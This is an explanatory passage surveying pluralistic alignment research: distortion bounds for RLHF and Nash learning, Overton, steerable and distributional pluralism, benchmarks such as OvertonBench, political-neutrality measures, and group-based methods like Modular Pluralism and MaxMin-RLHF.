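Gölz and colleagues treat RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original model as a fixed limit on how far the model may move, and show that the two are equivalent. Under this limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

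A version of their example with β = 5 has three answers, D, E and F. The original model gives D and E about equally often and hardly ever gives F, but most comparisons in the data include F. Of the judges, 97% value F at 1, D at 0.2 and E at 0, while the other 3% value E at 1 and the rest at 0. D wins 3.2% of its comparisons with F, and E wins 3.6%, because the small group almost always picks E over F. So E gets a higher score than D.

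The limit prevents the model from switching to F, and it ends up giving E nearly all the time. Average utility is then 0.03, compared with 0.19 if the model gave D. In a direct comparison, people would choose D over E 71% of the time, but the data contain almost no comparisons of that pair.

The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, also ranks models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues conclude that when β is large, a lower-ranked model could in the worst case be nearly β times as useful on average as the top one.

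In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model gives, rather than to RLHF itself. Their analysis caps the fitted scores. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Without a mismatch, distortion is at most a constant times β, the best possible rate of growth, though the constant may be larger than optimal. The loss increases with the mismatch, but the 2026 paper describes it as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

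This reply considerably weakens the case against RLHF, since developers can avoid most of the mismatch by having the original model generate the candidate answers. But training one model on comparisons of other models' answers, such as those in PRISM, still creates a mismatch. Gölz and colleagues also proved that RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit when the answers in a comparison depend on one another, as they do in the negatively correlated sampling that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used for Community Alignment. This result is a worst case, and negatively correlated sampling did well in simulated tests, but a method that brings out more disagreement can also take RLHF outside the conditions in which it is known to be safe.

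### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, does without scores for individual answers. It has three steps:

1. Developers train a model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first.
2. They set up a game between two players. Each player decides how often to give each answer, and both must stay close to the original model. A player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer minus the probability that they prefer the opponent's.
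3. They look for an equilibrium, which is a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average, and train the language model to answer in those proportions. One way to find the mix is to have the model compete against itself.

In the three-answer example, A beats B and C by 60% to 40%, so the equilibrium is to give A every time, whether or not C is an option. The mix becomes more varied when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) emphasises, in comparing the two methods, that no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time.

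Nash learning has a better guarantee because its mix wins at least half of the time, on average, against every permitted alternative, including the mix with the highest average utility. Converting that win rate into utility loses at most a factor of 2.53 at β = 5. The proof for RLHF compares its answer with the best one indirectly, through their win rates against all the other candidates, so the factor applies twice.

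These are the guarantees that Gölz and colleagues proved, with the formulas evaluated at β = 5:

| Method | No limit on changing the model | Model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF | above 2.53, at most 6.42 | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |

Nash learning's guarantee holds regardless of which pairs people compare, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing and there is plenty of data. The method requires no information about who the annotators are.

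But the guarantee concerns average utility and does little for minorities as such. If the students choose consistently, 80% of them prefer A, and Nash learning also always gives A. Munos and colleagues argue that their method can produce more varied answers than a reward model, and it does when majorities conflict. But when one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium without a limit is to give that answer every time, however large the dissenting minority.

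Other voting rules could use the same comparison data. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) reports that Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat, does well among deterministic rules on two kinds of distortion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Nash learning and similar alternatives make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

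### When one answer has to serve everyone

A defender of RLHF can reply that sometimes one answer has to serve everyone. A public website shows the same text to every visitor, and a chatbot needs a default reply for users it knows nothing about. Whatever rule is used to choose the answer, some people will get one they like less than another. Averaging may then be a fair rule, since the average utility of an answer is what a user picked at random can expect from it.

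The reply is a sound argument for maximising average utility, but RLHF does not reliably do that. In the student example, the answer that the minority needs has the higher average utility. The objection to RLHF there is that it counts how many people prefer each answer without considering how strongly they prefer it.

Averaging utility requires a common scale for weighing one person's mild annoyance against another's urgent need, and comparisons alone do not provide one. An average can also be swayed by the people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. A high average can still leave some people very badly off, which is why some methods protect the worst-off group instead. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

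Many uses of a chatbot do not require the same answer for everyone, because the model writes a new one for each user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups and two answers, where each group values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mix of the two answers has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each group its preferred answer raises the average to 1. Distortion as Gölz and colleagues define it compares a method only with the best fixed mix, so a method with a perfect distortion of 1 can still achieve only half of the possible utility.

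### From worst cases to measurements

The distortion bounds describe populations that mathematicians constructed to make a method fail. They show the limits of what a method can guarantee, not how much real users lose. Measuring that loss requires knowing how strongly people prefer each answer, which ordinary preference datasets do not record.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured one effect of hidden context in data for training chatbots. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each kind of judgement and on both together, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts,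 compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

The experiment makes the problem worse than it was in the original data. Prompts in the two halves of the dataset differed so much that a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. The result shows that pooling two standards can produce a reward model that serves neither well when the prompt does not reveal which one applies. As a remedy, the researchers propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score.

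In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion directly, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and tested Nash learning's output on people whose comparisons it had not used. They did this for everyone together and for five overlapping groups, defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. For each group, they compared the utility of Nash learning's output with that of the best fixed mix of coffees for that group.

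With perfectly consistent choices, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group did worst, so that group got about 78% of the utility its own best mix would have provided. Serving the four coffees at random did better, with a distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. A method that takes group membership into account reduced the worst-off group's distortion to 1.08.

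The researchers repeated the test with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing 16 different personas. For the worst-off group, Nash learning's distortion was 1.36, while random choice did much worse here, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Averaging therefore helped a great deal when some answers were bad for nearly everyone, but it hurt some groups when the differences were mostly a matter of taste.

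These losses are much smaller than the theoretical worst cases. With perfectly consistent choices, the bound is infinite. At β = 4, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 2.07 for the whole population, and its measured distortion for the worst-off group was 1.27 for coffee and 1.32 for the sky answers. The guarantee does not cover separate groups, so their distortion could have exceeded 2.07.

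However, coffee ratings and simulated personas are limited evidence about chatbots. Disagreements about religion or politics may be sharper than disagreements about coffee, and the researchers chose some groups because their tastes differed from the average. They also tested only small, fixed menus of options and compared their method with Nash learning, not RLHF, so the study does not measure how much worse off ordinary RLHF leaves users in real conversations.

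## Three targets for a pluralistic model

A developer who wants to do better than a single averaged reward has to decide what a model should do when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues defined three possible targets in the *Roadmap*. Overton pluralism means giving the range of reasonable answers to a contested question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective when asked to. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as a stated population does.

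### One question, three kinds of answer

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani apply all three targets to the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" They imagine that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

An Overton-pluralistic model describes all three positions to every user and gives reasons for each. It includes even the smallest group's view, because the percentages don't affect which positions appear.

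A steerable model must be given a condition to follow, which can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. If the condition is to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, the model would probably favour exemptions. A group does not settle the answer in the way a value does, because its members may disagree.

A distributional model gives one position per reply. If 100 people ask the question, about 50 get the case for broad expansion, 30 the case for exemptions and 20 the case for current access. This is useful to a researcher who wants to test a survey before paying real respondents. It works poorly for a resident who wants advice, because chance decides which position the resident reads.

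The *Roadmap* links each target to different uses: Overton pluralism to advice, steerable pluralism to customisation, and distributional pluralism to simulating populations. Some products, such as customer service chatbots, need none of them because they should usually tell everyone the same thing.

### A test for each target

Overton pluralism requires two measurements. Let H be the set of positions that people support and M the set of positions in the model's answer:

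coverage = (positions in both M and H) / (positions in H)

validity = (positions in both M and H) / (positions in M)

Suppose the model describes broad expansion, exemptions and a total ban on private cars, which no resident supports. Coverage and validity are both two-thirds. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position imaginable, but that would lower its validity. Someone also has to judge whether two passages express the same position, or a model could pad its answer with paraphrases.

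For steerable pluralism, a change in the answer is not enough. The change has to bring the model closer to the people or the value it is meant to represent. When a survey has measured a group's opinions, Wu and Bodhwani calculate:

improvement = D(model without the condition, group) − D(model with the condition, group)

D is a distance between two sets of answer shares. The usual choices are the ones that also test distributional pluralism. The simplest is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

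TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each distribution from their average. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance.

Suppose a survey finds that residents with limited mobility split 20/60/20 among broad expansion, exemptions and current access. Without any condition, the model splits 50/30/20, a total variation distance of 0.3 from the group. When instructed to answer as a member of the group, it chooses exemptions every time. The model is right to choose exemptions more often, but it overshoots the group's 60% and the distance grows to 0.4. The improvement is therefore −0.1, because the model has reduced the group to its most common answer. Where the condition is a value,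 there are no survey shares to match, so people have to judge whether the answer follows from that value.

A model can omit an opinion entirely and still be only a small distance from the population's distribution. If people split 70/20/10 across three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, the total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would give. The distance also depends on how researchers obtain the model's shares. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) cites a finding that models are generally more accurate when they state a population's percentages than when researchers sample answers from them.

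A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If it always describes all three positions on car-free streets, it has full coverage, but its replies do not vary, so they cannot match a 50/30/20 split. If it matches the split by giving one position per reply, each reply covers only a third of the positions. A model that follows every condition may still recommend broad expansion whenever the user sets none. One answer can convey both range and frequency by describing every position and stating how much support each has. The *Roadmap* suggests this to guard against false balance, but notes that models in 2024 struggled to do it.

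### Naming the reference population

The distribution of a model's answers can only match that of a particular population. On the GlobalOpinionQA question about democracy and the economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians put the economy first. A model that did so 41% of the time would match Americans exactly but differ from Russians by a total variation distance of 0.42. Saying that a model "reflects public opinion" therefore means little without specifying which population.

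Naming a country may not be enough either. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps the opinions of two equal groups, total variation shows how large the hidden errors are:

| Share choosing option A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The errors would not harm a forecast of the overall vote, but they would mislead anyone using the model to find out what one of the groups wants.

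Few studies make both the target and the population explicit. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by 14 October 2026, and only 29 specified one of the three targets and tested it against the judgements of a defined set of people. Some of the 29 appear more than once in their count:

| Target | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
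| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The empty cell for steerable pluralism partly reflects the review's coding rules, since steering usually targets a perspective narrower than that of a whole population. The two empty cells for Overton pluralism reflect a real gap in the research. Under the review's criteria, no study has tested whether a model covers the range of views that a particular country or social group considers defensible. A model could describe American disagreement about religion well and still leave out positions that are ordinary in India.

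### Benchmarks that keep judgements separate

Most benchmarks rank models by one score, which raises the same problem as a single reward. The *Roadmap* describes three kinds that do not:

- A multi-objective benchmark reports several scores separately, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model stays among the leaders unless another is at least as good on every score and better on one.
- A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can shift between objectives on request, for example by becoming more cautious for one user and more forthcoming for another.
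- A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen jury would rate an answer, then combines the ratings by a stated rule.

The choice of rule can decide which answer wins. Suppose three jurors rate one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all rate a second answer 0.5. The first has the higher average, 0.63, but serves one juror very badly. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules with a setting, α, that controls how much weight badly served jurors get. At α = 0 the rule is the ordinary average. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, and the second answer wins by 0.50 to 0.43. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off juror counts. Unlike ordinary RLHF, a jury benchmark makes the rule explicit and open to dispute, but it requires enough ratings to model each juror and assumes that different people's ratings share a common scale.

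### Whether alignment training narrows a model's answers

The *Roadmap* also presented early evidence that alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. It compared models before and after such training on GlobalOpinionQA and on a 120-question personality test. In 23 of 24 comparisons, training increased the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and people's. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The exception was a pair of OpenAI models on the personality test, and the researchers could not confirm that one was the trained version of the other. American and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart, closer to each other than any tested model, trained or not, was to either group.

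Multiple-choice questions force a model to pick one option, which may exaggerate the loss. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) re-examined the problem with questions that models answer in their own words. Before alignment training, a model might answer yes in one run, no in the next and go off topic in a third. After training, it tends to give a longer answer that combines points from several such runs and leaves out the irrelevant ones, so its replies become more alike. On this account, much of the apparent loss is a move from distributional to Overton pluralism. However, the paper's evidence on this point comes from yes-or-no questions, where a complete answer needs only two sides.

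Alignment training also seems to make models harder to steer. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (*Spectrum Tuning*, 2025) gave models examples such as a person's earlier survey answers and measured how well the models predicted the next one. Across 76 comparisons, post-trained models were significantly less accurate than their base versions in 35 and more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, by contrast, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The weakness therefore appears mainly when examples have to override what the model would otherwise expect.

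The same researchers repaired part of the damage with further training. They gave models a short description of a task followed by many sample outputs in random order, often all from one person. A model does best on this training by spreading its probability over every plausible output before seeing any samples, then adjusting as samples arrive. On 15 new multiple-choice comparisons, the resulting models assigned better probabilities than the base models in 14. Their single best guess was more accurate in only 3 and less accurate in 2, so the improvement was mostly in more realistic uncertainty.

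For creative writing, nobody can list the reasonable answers in advance, so Yang and colleagues converted texts into points in a space where similar texts lie close together. They counted a human text as reached if a model's text fell near it. On average, five open models reached 47% of human passages of Harry Potter fan fiction, while a second human sample of the same size reached 89%. In a task about unusual uses for everyday objects, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the share of human ideas the models reached from 21% to 50%. The share of the models' ideas that fell within the human range dropped from 97% to 92%, still above the 90% for people's own ideas. The study did not include versions of the models without alignment training, so it cannot show whether that training caused the gap.

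### Measuring and training Overton pluralism

The most direct test of Overton pluralism is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented that opinion, and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

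The method found six viewpoints on a gun control question. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted some regulation while affirming the right to own guns. A model that covered only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same model would score 0.66 on a second version that weights viewpoints by popularity.

Without weights, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. With weights, the average was 0.48, and seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score a model would get by covering only the most popular viewpoint on each question. Part of the shortfall may come from the threshold, because people in a large group can disagree about whether an answer represents them. The score also measures coverage but not validity, so adding views that nobody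 holds doesn't lower it.

New human ratings are expensive, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but obtained it by replacing one model's ratings at a time and keeping human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first in the predicted ranking and second to last in the human one.

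This weakness matters for methods that rely on automated scoring. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) used GRPO to train small models to cover more perspectives. The model writes a list of perspectives and then a summary for the reader. A program compares the list with reference perspectives and pairs each item with at most one of them, so that several similar sentences don't all get credit for the same view. The reward includes up to 1.5 for coverage, 0.3 for distinct perspectives and 0.2 for format. Without the reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer during training.

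| | Match with reference perspectives | Automated OvertonBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instructed to give several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after the new training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved the small model by 73% on the researchers' own test but by only 27% on the OvertonBench questions, where it no longer beat the much larger GPT-5.4. It outscored Modular Pluralism, which combines several specialised models, on both tests. The 73% gain shows that the trained model can reproduce a list of human views that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The 27% gain depends on an automated judge's scores. It is still unknown whether people would feel better represented.

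### Who decides which answers are reasonable

Coverage requires somebody to decide which positions belong on the list. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using experts, or polls with a minimum level of support. In OvertonBench, any opinion that enough participants share counts as a viewpoint, however weak the reasons for it.

Companies often set the standard themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic released an open-source test of political even-handedness. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test gave two of Anthropic's own Claude models 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Publishing the method lets outsiders check the scores, but the developer still chose what counts as even-handed. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that developers can approximate neutrality but no system can be truly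 neutral.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes to let the opposing sides judge whether an answer is neutral. Under his standard, maximum equal approval, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. He rejects the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments.

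Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 policy issues and converted the approval ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers were the models' ordinary replies, and others were either arguments for one side or a short paragraph for each side.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
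|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Equal approval is not enough. The two sides liked Grok's ordinary replies almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answer. The formal definition therefore first excludes any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. It then selects the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and each side's approval of it was less than 10% lower than its approval of an answer on its own side.

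The averages hide some strong objections. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People with such views object to including the other side, so better wording is unlikely to satisfy them.

Maximum equal approval can also conflict with coverage. Adding a viewpoint to an answer helps the model's OvertonBench score but may make the answer longer and less acceptable to people who don't hold that viewpoint. On the questions that OvertonBench shares with an earlier study of political slant, people tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more slanted (correlation of −0.41). This is only weak evidence of a conflict because the comparison includes just seven models.

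The approach still needs someone to define the sides. The experiment assumed two per issue. For harder cases, Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number of sides, k, and guaranteeing representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. This rule counts people and does not weigh arguments, but the choice of k determines which minorities are protected. The 20% who want to keep current access to the streets would have no guarantee with three sides and would need at least five to get one.

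Another objection is that treating unequal sides equally preserves the stronger side's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that openly favouring one side would drive the other to a different source, and that opponents often disagree about who holds the power. The first reply holds only for a minority that already counts as a side. The other two depend on the value of a source that everybody trusts, which not everyone will rank above correcting an injustice.

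### Questions that evidence can settle

Matching people's opinions is usually a bad aim when a question has a correct answer, because the model would repeat their misconceptions. Repeating them would suit a researcher simulating a survey, which would include those mistakes, but not a user who wants the facts. A chatbot can serve both by answering the question and reporting what people believe only when asked.

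The *Roadmap* therefore separates correct answers from reasonable ones. It calls an answer correct if evidence conclusively verifies it or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it. The second condition is risky because a mistake that nearly everyone makes would count as correct. On questions of value, a common opinion may also be harmful. The *Roadmap* suggests removing unreasonable answers before matching the shares of the rest, but someone still has to decide which answers are unreasonable.

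Stray and colleagues limited their test to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They still expect maximum equal approval to favour accuracy, because each side will rate misleading arguments from the other side lower. Nobody has tested this, and maximum equal approval offers no protection against a misconception that both sides share.

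Many disputes contain both kinds of question. Whether closing a street to cars reduces nearby shops' sales is a matter of evidence, but how much lost trade to accept for cleaner air is a matter of values. A pluralistic model can present several views on that trade-off and still give every user the same account of the evidence on sales.

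## Methods that fix groups or value dimensions in advance

Once developers have chosen a target for a pluralistic model, the most direct way to describe the people it should serve is to list predefined categories, which may be communities, demographic groups or values. The system makes a separate estimate for each category, then uses a rule to combine the estimates into an answer. These methods differ in which categories they list, where the estimates come from and how they combine them.

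### A model for each community

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, surround a general language model with smaller models that each stand for a community. They made six community models by training copies of Mistral 7B on news articles and social media posts, mostly American, with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant. A user's question goes to all six, and each writes a comment. The next step depends on the target:

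- For Overton pluralism, the general model receives all the comments and summarises them in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, the general model picks the comment that best reflects a requested attribute, such as a political party, and bases its answer on that comment.
- For distributional pluralism, the general model reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each possible answer. The result is a weighted sum, P = Σ wᵢPᵢ, where the weights add up to 1 and can follow each community's share of the population.

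Suppose the general model reads one comment for each of three communities and estimates their support for car-free streets at 70%, 40% and 10%. If the communities make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the city, the estimate for the whole city is 0.3 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 40%.

The general model needs no retraining, so the method works with commercial models whose weights are not public. With ChatGPT as the general model, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from national opinion on GlobalOpinionQA fell from 0.435 to 0.316. Among seven countries that the researchers examined separately, the method helped most for the United States and least for Nigeria, as one would expect from the training texts. The method's main attraction is that adding community models can repair such gaps. Adding one trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, and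 adding one for Asian cultures reduced it for Japan and India by 5.2%. Neither addition did much harm elsewhere.

The combining step loses many of the community comments. In an automated check, the general models' answers reflected only about half of them, and about a third of the sentences in those answers had no basis in any comment.

Newer general models may also benefit less from Modular Pluralism. In the original study, it raised ChatGPT's accuracy at predicting a demographic group's most common answer on OpinionQA from 53% to 56%. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three more recent models. Naming the group in the prompt gave 51% to 57% accuracy, while Modular Pluralism gave 39% to 48%. Comments from small models trained on political news may reduce accuracy when the general model already contains more information about the group.

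### Groups built from population statistics

Each community model gives a single view, as if the community agreed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to represent disagreement inside groups too. Their method, published in September 2026, takes a survey question and a country and estimates how people there would answer, without using any survey answers:

1. It builds groups. Age and gender always count, and a language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question. Software forms every combination and estimates its share of the population by multiplying published figures. If half the population is female and 30% has a degree, for example, women with degrees get 15%. A language model then removes combinations it judges implausible.
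2. It writes perspectives. For each remaining group, a language model describes a typical member and one to three opinions that such a person might hold.
3. It estimates answers. A language model answers the question from each perspective, giving a probability for every option. Software averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups, either by population share or with equal weights.

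The researchers also ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance from real opinion on GlobalOpinionQA, with equal weights wherever there were groups. A lower distance means a closer match.

| | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
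| Demographic Pluralism | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| Without demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| With groups, one perspective each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |

Removing the groups made the estimates worse for all four models, but between 36% and 65% of the improvement over Modular Pluralism remained. Keeping the groups but giving each only one perspective produced worse estimates than removing them. On a smaller set of questions about health and the environment, removing the groups slightly improved the results for Mistral 7B and worsened them for the other three models. The experiment is stronger evidence for generating several perspectives than for sorting them by demographic group.

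Weighting groups equally also gave better results than weighting them by population share for every model on GlobalOpinionQA. This suggests errors in the group opinions, the group sizes or both, because correct values would reproduce the national result exactly. Wu and colleagues found that larger groups tended to have larger errors. The group sizes are also unreliable, because they come from multiplying published figures, which assumes that attributes such as religion and education are unrelated. For countries with suitable survey records, the researchers checked individual groups with Qwen2.5 7B. The average distance was 0.27 for groups and 0.21 for countries, so the model was less accurate for groups than the national figures suggest.

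A published example shows how the groups can misrepresent a population. For a question about Germany's influence in the European Union, the method divided Belgians into 29 groups by age, gender, education and religion. Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education had an estimated share of 11%, while the smallest group had 0.015%. Under equal weights, every group counts for 3.4%. The list also contains no Muslims over 65 and no Muslims with higher education. Multiplying shares as the method does would give Muslim men of working age with higher education about 1%. A language model removed this group as implausible but kept the one with 0.015%.

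### Protecting the worst-off group

A weighted average can leave one group badly served, whatever the weights. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead look for the model that gives the worst-off group the highest average reward:

maximise over models π: min over groups u of E[r_u] − β × KL

Here E[r_u] is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the language model's answers, and the last term is RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. Under the max–min rule, the college chatbot from the earlier example explains the grant, because doing so raises the lowest utility from 0 to 0.5.

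The method learns which group each annotator belongs to. It starts with several reward models and repeats two steps, a procedure known as expectation–maximisation. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, then retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

Developers still have to choose the number of groups beforehand, use a dataset that records which comparisons came from the same annotator, and set a common scale for the groups' scores. The common scale is needed because only the gaps between a reward model's scores affect its fit. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores would leave the fit unchanged, but the group it represents might then never count as the worst-off.

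Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on users simulated by GPT-4. Sixty of these users came from two groups with opposing preferences. Set to find two groups, the algorithm sorted all sixty correctly after four rounds. By contrast, when the majority was ten times as large as the minority, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the groups were the same size, it predicted the same users' choices correctly about 70% of the time.

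The researchers then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model:

| Share of comparisons won | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF, ten times as many users in A | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Protecting group B did not worsen results for group A in this test. However, the comparison used only 50 prompts, so each figure could easily be off by seven percentage points or more. The two groups were also artificially distinct, and the algorithm was given the correct number of groups from the start, whereas real annotators may not fall into a few clear types.

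Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) pursue a similar aim with groups that developers label in advance, such as demographic groups or teams within a company. Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, doesn't need a separate reward model.

The max–min rule ignores how many people gain and by how much. Suppose answer A gives 95% of people a utility of 0.9 and the other 5% a utility of 0.30, while answer B gives the same groups 0.4 and 0.31. The rule chooses B, so the larger group loses 0.5 for the smaller group to gain 0.01. A defender can reply that such cases are rare or that a minimum standard for everyone justifies the loss, but the rule doesn't limit how much the larger group can lose.

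### Adjustable weights on fixed values

A list can also consist of values. Developers train one reward model for each value, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and combine the scores:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

An operator or user who cares more about harmlessness raises its weight, w₂, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high combined score. The weights are easy to understand, and changing them doesn't require new comparisons.

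Some good compromises can never win under a weighted sum of value scores. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two values with weights w₁ and w₂. The balanced answer's total is 0.45 × (w₁ + w₂). The better extreme answer's total is the larger weight, which is always at least half of w₁ + w₂. So an extreme answer wins for any non-negative weights that are not both zero. The balanced answer would have to score more than 0.5 on both values to win at equal weights.

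RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by β, weakens this result. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and both weights are 0.5, the trained model gives the balanced answer 23% of the time at β = 0.1 and 0.3% of the time at β = 0.01. The trained model never gives the balanced answer more often than the better of the two extreme answers.

Alternating between the extremes yields an average of (0.5, 0.5) over many users, which may satisfy a developer who looks only at averages, but each reader gets an answer that fails completely on one value. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score would select the balanced one, as would using the geometric mean that Sorensen and colleagues describe for jury benchmarks. Both rules require scores on different values to be comparable.

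According to *MPO* (2025), weighted rewards and MaxMin-RLHF both take a lot of computation, because each needs several reward models and further reinforcement learning, and their training tends to become unstable when objectives compete.

VALUEFLOW, by Kim and colleagues, uses a much longer list, with 32 values from four sources: Schwartz's theory of basic human values, moral foundations theory, a set of duties and a set of rights. It prompts the language model, without retraining it, to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value.

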